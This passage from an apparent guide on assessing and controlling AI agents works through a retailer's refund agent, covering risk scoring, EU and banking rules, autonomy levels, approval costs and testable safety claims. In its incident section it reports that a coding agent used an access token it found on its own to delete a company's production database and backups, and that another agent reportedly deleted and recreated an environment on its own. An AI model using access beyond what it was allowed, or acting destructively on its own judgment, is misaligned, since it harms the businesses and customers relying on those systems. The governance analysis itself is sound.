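Using the highest score prevents low scores on some dimensions from offsetting a high score on another. An agent that scores 3 on action authority and 1 on everything else would total 14, the same as the drafting agent. An average would therefore treat the two as equally risky, even though only one can execute transactions. An assessor could lower the average further by adding harmless dimensions to the list, but the maximum would stay at 3.

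Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to their proposed reliability records for agents in finance. They set minimum safety requirements, called floors, and an agent that fails one cannot get a record, however well it performs on average.

The drawback is that the high class is very broad. Twelve dimensions with three scores each allow 531,441 combinations. One is low, 4,095 are medium, and the rest, more than 99 percent, are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of agents rated high may differ. Totals in the high class run from 14 to 36, and the retailer cannot tell from the class alone whether an agent has one serious problem or twelve.

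Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that their rule is too restrictive. Agents in a high risk class face controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may need board approval. These requirements could discourage useful tools that have one risky feature. Their example is the software that Britain's National Health Service uses to turn conversations with patients into notes. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards.

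The reply is persuasive about offsetting, but the controls could still be out of proportion to the risk. An outside validation of the refund agent might cost more than the agent could lose in a short pilot with a low cap. A retailer could keep the agent in the high risk class and adjust that class's controls to the sums at stake.

An average uses more of the information and changes less when one score is wrong. But it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which nothing in the rubric supports. It also contains hidden weights. Data sensitivity, persistence, aggregation risk and data egress all concern data in some way, so data makes up a third of the average even though no one chose that weight.

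Weighted scoring makes those choices explicit. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a platform for managing chains of shops in which software scores each task before an agent carries it out. The score is

R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × boundary + 0.15 × failures

The operation value is 0 for reading, 0.3 for changing one record and 0.7 for changing a batch. The objects value is the number of business objects affected, scaled to between 0 and 1. The boundary value is 1 if the task crosses between brands or locations and 0 otherwise. The last value is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. Tasks scoring up to 0.25 can get light checks, those scoring up to 0.60 get standard checks, and the rest get full checks. Pan and Hou set the weights and thresholds using 120 expert-labelled tasks.

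A single refund would count as changing one record. If the other three values were close to zero, its score would be 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.11, well within the range for light checks. Pan and Hou therefore add an override that keeps any task that changes data out of the light category. Like taking the maximum, this override lets one factor raise the class even when the others are low, which the weighted score alone doesn't ensure.

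The weights are also value judgements. Crossing a boundary adds 0.25, about as much as turning a read into a batch change (0.245). That weighting may suit a retail chain, but a hospital might consider a batch change to prescriptions far worse than a query across two sites.

The override as published also has a flaw. The condition for standard checks is a score of at most 0.60 or any change to data, and full checks apply only to the remaining tasks. Read literally, the rule gives every task that changes data standard checks at first, even the largest batch changes, though the system can raise the level of checking during a task. Pan and Hou's description assigns the largest batch changes to full checks, so the formula probably contains a mistake. A team that adopts any scoring rule should first test it on a few extreme cases whose proper class is obvious.

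For the retailer, the highest score is the safest basis for the risk class, and the total can help staff decide which of several high-risk deployments to examine first. Neither measures dangerous combinations, so someone still has to trace how a hostile message could lead to a payment or a leak.

### The case against risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a list of dimensions. This is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, published the best-known criticism in 2008 in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

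Cox showed mathematically that a risk matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Suppose the retailer calls an error frequent if it happens at least ten times a week, and severe if it costs at least $100. Its matrix rates errors that are neither as low risk, and errors that are frequent but not severe as medium. Nine wrong refunds of $90 a week would then be rated low, although they cost $810, while eleven wrong refunds of $10 would be rated medium and cost $110.

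Matrices can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox called range compression. He found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They perform worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A refund agent may well fit this pattern, with many small overpayments and an occasional large fraud.

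He also objected to the inputs, because no objective rule determines an event's severity category when its consequences are uncertain. Two people may give the same risk opposite ratings because one has the typical outcome in mind and the other the worst.

Defenders of matrices can reply that calculating an expected loss is often no better, because it requires a probability, and before a pilot a team may have only a guess. A precise figure based on a guess can mislead people more than a rating of "medium". Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind the ratings. His criticism applies most strongly when an organisation uses a matrix to rank risks or divide a budget, and less when it uses one only to decide which projects need a closer look.

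ARC has some of the same weaknesses as a risk matrix, though it isn't one because it has no separate scale for likelihood. Its high class groups a wide range of agents together, and its scores depend on interpretation. The retailer can avoid part of the problem by measuring the harm from wrong refunds in dollars, where it has figures, and keeping classes for harms such as a privacy breach.

### When assessors disagree

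Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of their method. They try to reduce the subjectivity with detailed criteria and guidance, but they do not report testing whether different people give the same agent the same scores.

The drafting configuration's risk class can depend on how an assessor reads the word "regulated". Its data sensitivity score is 2 because the records are confidential, but regulated data scores 3, and privacy law in many countries regulates customers' names and addresses. An assessor who counts the records as regulated for that reason would put the agent in the high class, even though it only writes drafts. An assessor who instead gave action authority a 2, because drafting creates content, would leave the class at medium.

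The maximum rule makes such disagreements more important because a single 3 puts the deployment in the high class. One wrong score can move the average of the twelve dimensions by no more than 0.17. Suppose an assessor has a 5 percent chance on each dimension of giving a 3 that most colleagues would consider wrong. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a rule based on the highest of many scores needs precise definitions.

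Rating an agent too high wastes time and money, but missing a class 3 agent could let a dangerous one through with too few controls. This is a reason to accept some false alarms. The criteria still need to be specific, because staff who see nearly every project in the high class may stop taking it seriously.

Two people can score the deployment separately and compare the results. If their scores differ, the cause is usually a missing fact about the system or a term they read differently, and the team can settle either before the pilot. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement. The team can use the higher class until the disagreement is resolved.

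### Legal classes under the EU AI Act

An organisation chooses its internal risk classes, but legislators and regulators also define categories. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes special duties on two groups of systems that it defines as high-risk. The first is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

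These duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act to postpone them. The start date for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The postponed duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. A pilot that starts in late 2026 could still be running when the duties for Annex III uses begin.

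The legal class depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The law firm Gowling WLG advises providers to describe that purpose consistently in all their materials, and warns that Annex III covers more enterprise software than many firms expect, especially in human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. Annex III does not list handling refunds for cracked kettles. It does list assessing creditworthiness, which the retailer's agent could be doing if it were also used to decide which customers may pay in instalments.

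Adding a person to the process does not change the risk class. The European Commission takes this position in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, which explain how it interprets the Act. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning as being that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026.

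Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with an Annex III use may be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. A provider who relies on it must meet the legal conditions, which do not include a low score under ARC or any other internal method.

### Banking supervision in the United States and Singapore

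The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers models that banks use for purposes such as estimating losses. A model's materiality is based on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. More material models warrant closer oversight.

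The guidance excludes AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but their exclusion does not mean they are low-risk. The footnote that excludes them leaves a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance omits. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

Liu and colleagues cite SR 26-2 as a reason to put customer-facing transaction agents in at least the medium class, although they recognise elsewhere in the paper that SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI. A bank may have good reasons to assign that class, but it cannot derive the class from SR 26-2.

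More specific US guidance may follow. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to request information on how banks use AI, including agents. The request was still planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Singapore, by contrast, has included agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines in November 2025. In its announcement, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS asked firms to assess the materiality of each AI use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it.

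MAS issued the final version of its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. Firms should meet the first set of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first set covers oversight and risk assessment, the second covers controls over the life of a system, and the guidelines apply to AI agents. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

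Singapore's final guidelines require firms to consider the consequences of poor performance and the extent of the system's autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where a failure is unlikely to cause material harm, but credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, autonomy does not affect the legal class.

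### Why a low internal score cannot lower a legal class

A tool might read job applications and suggest a ranking to a recruiter, who makes every decision. It cannot send messages or change records. Under ARC, it might score 2 on data sensitivity and 1 on everything else, giving it the same medium class as the drafting agent. However, Annex III covers recruitment, so the tool would be high-risk under the Act. The Article 6(3) exception would not apply, because ranking applicants involves profiling them.

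The internal risk class and the legal class under the EU AI Act measure different things. The internal score reflects the agent's permissions, data and controls, all of which the organisation can change. The legal class protects people affected by certain kinds of decision. These people did not take part in the scoring, and bad advice may harm them as much as a bad automatic action. A low internal score cannot cancel the legal class, because companies could then set their own legal duties by adjusting a questionnaire.

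An internal class can still be stricter than the law. The refund agent that pays after approval is rated high under ARC, although handling refunds is not an Annex III use. The retailer also has its own reasons to control payments. Other laws, such as those on privacy and consumer rights, apply in any case. The retailer should record the legal and internal classes separately and apply the stricter control wherever they overlap. If it later gives the agent a new purpose, it must recheck the legal class, even if the model, tools and permissions stay the same.

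## Choosing the starting level

The refund agent is in the high risk class whether it waits for approval or pays refunds on its own, so the retailer can't use the class to decide which of these levels to pilot. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes how ExxonMobil chooses a level, starting with the most autonomy the agent could handle and working down.

### ExxonMobil's procedure

1. Assess what the system can technically do, and give it a capability level from C1 to C5.
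2. Take the highest autonomy level that this capability allows.
3. Ask whether the risk at that autonomy level is acceptable. If it is, authorise the level.
4. If it is not, go down one level and ask again. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, do not deploy the system in its current form. Redesign it.

| Capability level | What the system can do | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | A1 |
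| C2 | Reasons well enough to help people make decisions | A2 |
| C3 | Plans, calls tools and completes tasks that people define | A3 |
| C4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | A4 |
| C5 | Monitors itself, adapts and runs whole operations | A5 |

An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy level it can start at, and the choice within that limit depends on how much risk the organisation considers acceptable. ExxonMobil decides this with risk questionnaires and trained advisers that it already used for other AI systems, and the researchers suggest that other companies use their own methods. The procedure therefore puts the questions in a sensible order but leaves the organisation to settle the hardest one, how much risk to accept.

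The refund agent fits C3 because it plans a few steps and calls tools to complete a task that people have defined. Its ceiling is A3, so the retailer rules out A4, where the agent pays without approval, before considering risk. At A3, an employee approves each payment. If the retailer accepts that risk, it chooses A3. Otherwise it goes down to A2, where the agent only drafts. An assessor who rated the agent C4 would start at A4 and reach A3 only after judging it unacceptable for the agent to pay without approval.

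The last step down, from A2 to A1, could increase the risk, because an A1 agent may act when someone calls it. At the retailer, an employee could press a button marked "refund this order" and the agent would make the payment, which could be riskier than drafting. To make sure that each step down reduces the risk, the team should not add tools or permissions when it lowers the level.

The procedure also selects the highest acceptable level, even if the extra autonomy brings little benefit. The World Economic Forum recommends that organisations record the expected benefit before they commit to a deployment. If approving payments took the retailer almost no time or money, it would have little reason to let the agent pay without approval, even if it could tolerate the risk.

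### Two systems held below their ceiling

ExxonMobil has explained its choice of level for two of its systems. One repairs a data platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents, which locate a gap, read the job logs to find the cause and start a backfill job that reloads the missing records. The ExxonMobil researchers rated the system C4 because it turns a goal into a series of tasks, but the company runs it at A3, with a supervisor who approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them.

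An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt data that other systems use, lower data quality unnoticed or waste computing power. The researchers still considered A3 acceptable because staff can check the results against the real data and reverse the repairs. Each specialised agent also works through only three or four steps at a time. The researchers would also accept A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out. The company could move between A2 and A3 without reassessing the system's capability.

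This argument relies on someone noticing a bad repair. If a reversible job damages the data without anyone noticing, other systems may use the wrong figures before the job is reversed.

The other system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases and procedures, interprets equipment drawings and runs calculations to size equipment. The researchers rated it C3 and the company runs it at A2, so it makes recommendations but takes no action on physical or production systems. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting them often takes unwritten practical knowledge. If they install equipment of the wrong size in a well, they cannot undo the decision.

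Both systems run one level below their ceiling, but the researchers do not make this a rule. They say the highest level can be appropriate when an organisation understands the risks and manages them well. The two cases differ in whether people can check the result and whether they can undo it.

An employee can compare the refund agent's proposed refund with the order and the policy, much as data engineers can check a repair. But the retailer cannot recover the money after payment, which is closer to the case of the equipment in the well. This favours checking refunds before payment over auditing them afterwards.

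ExxonMobil's examples show how a company reasoned, but they are weak evidence that it chose correctly, because the researchers report no error rates for either system and do not compare results at different autonomy levels.

### Autonomy as both a cause and a result of risk

A team deciding whether a risk is acceptable can end up reasoning in a circle if it uses the agent's autonomy to assess the risk and the risk to set the autonomy. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make harm more likely, so the team needs to know the agent's autonomy before it can assess the risk. But in IMDA's case study of Dayos, a company whose agent handles IT requests, the risk class determined how much autonomy the agent received.

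Dayos avoided this problem by leaving autonomy out of its scores. Its scoring questions are all about the request, so the answers do not depend on the autonomy level the company later chooses. This approach is simple, but it can miss risks that autonomy creates. For example, an early mistake can spread through several later steps if nobody checks the work between them.

A more general solution is to classify each candidate posture as a separate deployment. The team specifies each candidate's autonomy, tools and controls, then assesses it as if it were already running. Because autonomy is set before each assessment, the assessment does not depend on its own result. The team can then compare the classes and choose a posture. ExxonMobil uses a similar procedure, assessing one level at a time.

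The retailer can do this with the twelve-dimension rubric from Liu and colleagues, in which a score of 3 on any dimension puts a deployment in the high risk class. The table shows the three scores that matter most and adds a fourth candidate, which sends its own replies but cannot make payments.

| Candidate posture | Autonomy | Action authority | Blast radius | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Medium |
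| Sends its own replies but cannot pay | 2 | 2 | 3 | High |
| Pays after approval | 1 | 3 | 3 | High |
| Pays alone under a cap | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | High |

Requiring approval for the paying agent lowers only its autonomy score, so its risk class stays high. Removing its power to pay lowers the class to medium, as long as employees also send the replies. An agent that writes directly to customers would stay high-risk because it is public-facing.

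Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, the risk class determines the maximum initial authority and the evidence the organisation needs before release. The retailer could therefore still run the approval deployment, despite its high risk class, if it can meet the requirements for that class. Otherwise, it could choose drafting. The rubric gives no reason to prefer approval to letting the agent pay alone, so the retailer also needs to estimate the money at stake.

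### When approval pays for itself

If every request leads to a proposed refund and a share *p* of the proposals is wrong, an agent that pays refunds without human approval costs the company $80,000*p* a week.

Approval costs $1,500 a week in reviewers' time, and reviewers still miss some wrong payments. If their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they detect, is 80 percent, the remaining 20 percent go through and cost $16,000*p* a week. The total weekly cost with approval is then $1,500 + $16,000*p*.

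The two costs are equal when $64,000*p* = $1,500, which gives an error rate of about 2.3 percent. Below that rate, approval costs more than it saves.

| Share of wrong proposals | Weekly cost without approval | Weekly cost with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $800 | $1,660 |
| 2.34% (break-even) | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| 3% | $2,400 | $1,980 |
| 5% | $4,000 | $2,300 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $3,100 |

The 80 percent catch rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In general, the break-even error rate is

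review cost per case ÷ (catch rate × loss per wrong refund)

or $1.50 ÷ (0.8 × $80) here. If reviewers caught only half the wrong proposals, the break-even rate would rise to 3.75 percent. At a catch rate of 20 percent it would be about 9.4 percent. Even perfect reviewers would not pay for themselves below an error rate of about 1.9 percent.

The same calculation can help the retailer set a cap. A review is worth its $1.50 cost if the catch rate times the error rate times the refund amount is more than $1.50. With an 80 percent catch rate and a 1 percent error rate, that is true for refunds above $187.50. The retailer could then let the agent pay smaller refunds and send larger ones to an employee. But this assumes that small and large refunds are equally likely to be wrong, and a dishonest customer who learned the cap could keep every claim just below it.

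These averages leave out rare large losses, which is their greatest weakness. Suppose someone finds a wording that reliably produces undeserved refunds, and 500 people use it in one week. At $80 each, the retailer would lose $40,000, more than it would spend on six months of reviews. If reviewers caught 80 percent of these claims, approval would save $32,000. With an ordinary error rate of 1 percent, approval costs $860 a week more than it saves, so it would break even if one such attack happened every 37 weeks.

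Before the pilot, nobody can reliably estimate how often such an attack would occur. Its effect depends on the retailer's size, since a $40,000 loss might be small for a national chain but could close a small shop. The calculation also omits other losses, such as delays, correct refunds that reviewers reject and leaks of customers' data. It doesn't cover the drafting deployment, in which employees make the payments and probably need more than three minutes per case. The retailer should treat the break-even rate as one consideration and set a separate limit on the loss it can accept.

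### Whether to start low

The retailer does not know the agent's error rate before the pilot, which is the main reason to start with less autonomy than results may eventually justify. The World Economic Forum recommends conservative autonomy settings and limited permissions for first releases. Any later increase requires new evidence and an updated authorisation.

The retailer's figures support this approach. Four weeks of approval cost $6,000, all of which is wasted if the agent makes no mistakes. If the error rate is 10 percent, the four weeks would cost a total of $12,400 with approval and $32,000 without it. Approval would then save $19,600, more than three times the most it could waste. The retailer would also learn how many proposals its reviewers reject, although the true number of errors would be higher because reviewers miss some.

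A low starting level has drawbacks. Customers wait longer, and employees spend time checking work that may be correct. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. If people approve everything during the pilot, the company also learns little about how customers would behave once they knew that nobody was checking small refunds.

The alternative is to match the level to the task from the beginning, as Dayos did. Its agent handles password resets, access requests and questions about ticket status without an engineer. The employee who made each request confirms the proposed solution, and a reviewer audits a sample of cases every two weeks. For harder problems, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent finds a probable cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle security changes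 or release software into live systems.

Dayos replaced its ticketing system within 45 days and says this saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. The case study gives no error rate, so the savings do not show that the autonomy levels were safe. The risk classes also appear to overlap. Access requests are in the lowest class and permission changes are in the highest, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission.

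The disagreement is partly about how much an organisation already knows. A team with good records of a routine task may have enough evidence to give the agent more autonomy immediately. The refund agent is a poorer candidate for early autonomy because it reads messages from strangers, some of whom will try to deceive it. If the agent's credential is narrow enough, the retailer can still let it look up orders without approval from the first day. The retailer can require approval for every payment until it has measured the agent's error rate.

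According to Liu and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which are at the top of the scale. One reason to accept this limit is that a person watching the agent can notice a problem that the designers did not foresee. If the agent works entirely alone, the rules set in advance have to cover everything.

A ban on fully autonomous agents could rule out systems in which human involvement would make matters worse. Hsu and colleagues' card-fraud system, for instance, acts too fast for a person to step in. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on the definition, because people set its limits but do not approve its decisions. The ExxonMobil researchers do not forbid A5, but they would require much stronger justification for it.

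The dispute makes little difference to the retailer's first pilot. Even the agent that pays refunds without approval has a cap and passes larger ones to an employee, so a ban on full autonomy would not rule out any of the retailer's candidates. For payments, starting with approval is better because the extra cost is small and known, while the possible loss is unknown and could be large.

### Making the posture enforceable

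After choosing a posture, the retailer has to keep the agent within it. The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written authorisation, sorts actions into permitted actions, which need no approval at the time, conditional actions, which must pass a checkpoint, and prohibited actions.

The Forum does not consider the control design complete until every limit on the agent's authority has a technical enforcement point. For the approval deployment, part of the profile could look like this:

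| Action | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Read order records | Permitted | A read-only credential for the order database |
| Draft a reply | Permitted | No credential for sending messages |
| Pay a refund | Conditional | The payment service holds the request until an employee accepts it |
| Change a customer's bank details | Prohibited | No tool or credential for the task |

None of these controls relies on the agent's prompt. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends that the system enforce human approval too, where possible. The World Economic Forum says no critical limit should depend solely on supervision by another AI system.

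The profile also contains a register of consequential events, meaning those that significantly affect matters such as money, safety, legal duties or customers. For each event, the team records the action, why it matters, whether it is reversible, the required checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. For a refund, the retailer's team would record that money leaves the company's account and cannot be recovered. The payment service would provide the checkpoint, a trained customer-service employee would approve the payment and a supervisor would decide doubtful cases.

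If the retailer later allowed the agent to send its own replies, it would need another entry, because a reply can promise money.

A checkpoint can be a fixed rule in software instead of a person. The World Economic Forum accepts such rules, especially where there are too many actions for people to review. For example, a payment service can reject any refund above the cap. The rule applies in the same way to every request, but it does not establish whether a $60 refund is justified.

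The playbook's spending caps mainly cover the cost of running the agent. An agent that repeats the same plan or keeps calling a tool can run up a large computing bill without paying any refunds. The Forum suggests limits on total spending, cost per task or the rate of activity. Payments to customers come under the agent's permissions for financial actions, so the retailer needs separate limits for them.

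A limit on each refund would still allow hundreds of small wrong payments, so the retailer could also limit the weekly total. Based on its figures, it expects to refund at most $80,000 a week. A limit slightly above that amount would rarely interrupt normal work but would stop the payments if a fault made the agent keep issuing refunds.

### Two agents with too much authority

In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times later linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided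 on its own to delete and recreate an environment.

Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

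PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default and that users configure what it may do. A repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

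Amazon and the newspaper disagree about how much the AI contributed, and the public evidence does not resolve the dispute. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but nobody has shown that an engineer would have chosen to. Even by Amazon's account, the access controls allowed more than the company intended.

IMDA recommends the common rule that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. If Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, as Amazon's explanation suggests, it could have had too much authority even under this rule. A team therefore has to check an employee's access before passing it to an agent.

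A clearer case occurred at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

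Most of the published details come from the founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent was working in a staging environment, which is separate from the live service, when it ran into a credential problem. It then found an access token elsewhere and used it to delete a storage volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS intended the token for a limited function, but that it carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The backups were on the same volume, so the agent deleted them too.

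Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, a single request containing a token and the volume's identifier. Railway has since recovered the data, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, although earlier reports described permanent gaps. Railway also now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Its dashboard already offered that protection, but the programming interface the agent used did not.

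After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its instructions. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own actions may be inaccurate. The agent's permissions are better documented, and they show how it could do so much damage. Crane made a similar point about written instructions, calling them "advisory, not enforcing" in a post quoted in The Indian Express article *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

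The retailer could make the same mistake even if the agent's own credential cannot release a payment. An old payment key in a file the agent can read would let it bypass the approval gate. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The retailer should try to pay a refund without approval, change a customer's bank details and use every credential it can find in the agent's environment. If any of these attempts succeeds, the agent has more authority than its profile allows.

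## The written rationale and the tests behind it

The retailer now has a candidate for the first day of its pilot, the approval deployment, but still has to argue in writing that it is safe enough. A testable rationale makes claims that a result could disprove and gives the evidence for each one. Calling the agent "accurate and well controlled" gives a reviewer nothing to check, because almost any result would fit that description.

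### A claim that a test can disprove

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for such statements, the bounded claim. The organisation claims that an agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated operating domain, for stated classes of action and under stated controls. The operating domain is the setting the agent is meant for, including its use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. For a deployment D, they write the scope of the claim as

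S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the tier, O the operating domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls. The organisation claims nothing about what the agent does outside this scope.

The retailer could write its claim like this:

> The refund agent works reliably at tier T2 on written refund requests from the retailer's own customers. At this tier it may read order records, draft replies and create pending refunds, but it may not send messages, release payments or change bank details. Its order credential is read-only, the payment service holds every refund until an employee accepts it, and the system logs every tool call.

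The World Economic Forum's profile treats paying a refund as a conditional action, but Hsu and colleagues allow only permitted and prohibited ones. The claim therefore splits the payment into creating a pending refund, which the agent may do, and releasing it, which only an employee may do. Hsu and colleagues make a similar split in their example of a coding agent, which may propose a change to shared code but may not merge it.

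Each part of the claim can fail separately. The tier is wrong if the approval log shows employees accepting everything by reflex. The domain part fails if the agent acts on a request outside its domain, such as a warranty claim, instead of passing it on. The action part fails if the agent's credential can release a payment, even if the agent has never tried to. The controls part fails if the documents describe a hold on refunds that nobody has switched on.

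"Reliably" also needs a definition. Hsu and colleagues propose that the organisation set its floors, the pass-or-fail conditions, before testing begins. One of their floors for an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts is that its draft reports contain no invented facts. The retailer could require that no payment goes out unless an employee has accepted it, and that no draft contains another customer's details. If the retailer chose these conditions after seeing the results, it could pick ones the agent had already met.

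### Where each statement comes from

The same sentence can have very different support in two rationales, so Hsu and colleagues label every important entry with its source. The table applies their five labels to the statement that the payment service holds every refund.

| Source label | Support for the statement |
|---|---|
| Measured | The team tried to pay refunds without approval, and the service held them |
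| Read from configuration | The setting for the hold is on in the running system |
| Taken from a document | A signed design document describes the hold |
| Attested | The named owner of the service vouches for the hold |
| Absent | Nobody has supplied any evidence |

The labels also make conflicts visible. In Hsu and colleagues' example, a policy gives an agent read-only access, but its credential allows it to write. A rationale based on the policy alone would be wrong, and readers could not tell. Under their scheme, the record includes both the policy and the credential until someone tests which one describes the agent's real limits.

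A measured entry is not necessarily better than the others. For example, three attempts in a test copy of the payment service would establish little about the live service. From the label, a reviewer knows to ask questions such as where the test ran and how many attempts it included.

### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim at three levels.

- **Level 1, asserted.** The organisation compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent.
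- **Level 2, validated.** The organisation tests the agent in its own environment. It may then claim that no critical control failed under the conditions it tested.
- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests and signs the report.

The tier, the domain, the actions and the controls each get a level, and the lowest of the four becomes the headline level. This stops an organisation from advertising an independent check of its access controls when it has only asserted that its reviewers pay attention.

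Suppose the retailer tests the domain, the actions and the controls itself, and so reaches Level 2 on all three. Hsu and colleagues consider approval logs from the actual deployment indispensable for judging the tier, but none exist before the pilot. The tier would probably stay at Level 1, making the headline level 1 too. A claim with nothing tested would have the same headline level, so a reviewer needs to see all four levels.

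The level describes the strength of the evidence about an agent, not how well or safely the agent works. An untested agent may work perfectly, and an independent assessor may confirm that a dangerous agent does what its owner claims. Level 3 is still mostly an idea, because Hsu and colleagues have not settled who would qualify as an assessor or what conflict-of-interest rules would apply. Level 2 is a realistic aim for a small pilot.

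The choice of tests matters more than the choice of starting autonomy level. Before launch, the retailer can consult vendor reports and public benchmarks, test the refund agent in its own environment, attack it with hostile input, and run it on live requests without using the outputs. Live requests are the closest to the agent's actual work, while vendor reports and benchmarks are the furthest from it.

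### Vendor reports and public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Vendor reports and benchmark scores cost the retailer almost nothing and can help it decide which models to try. Hsu and colleagues accept that a strong product result can reduce the evidence still needed for a deployment. But the World Economic Forum warns that standard model benchmarks often miss tool misuse and failures that spread between systems.

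Headline scores can also hide how much reliability the tester required. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes a tracker called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tracker estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

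METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The post's other figures imply an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour, so raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent cut the task length by a factor of about eleven.

The gap comes from the curve that METR fits to the results. The predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and for Opus 4.6 it falls gradually. The relation is

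80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β measures how steeply success falls with task length. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.58.

Part of the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons may come from the method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced the results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which was still less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

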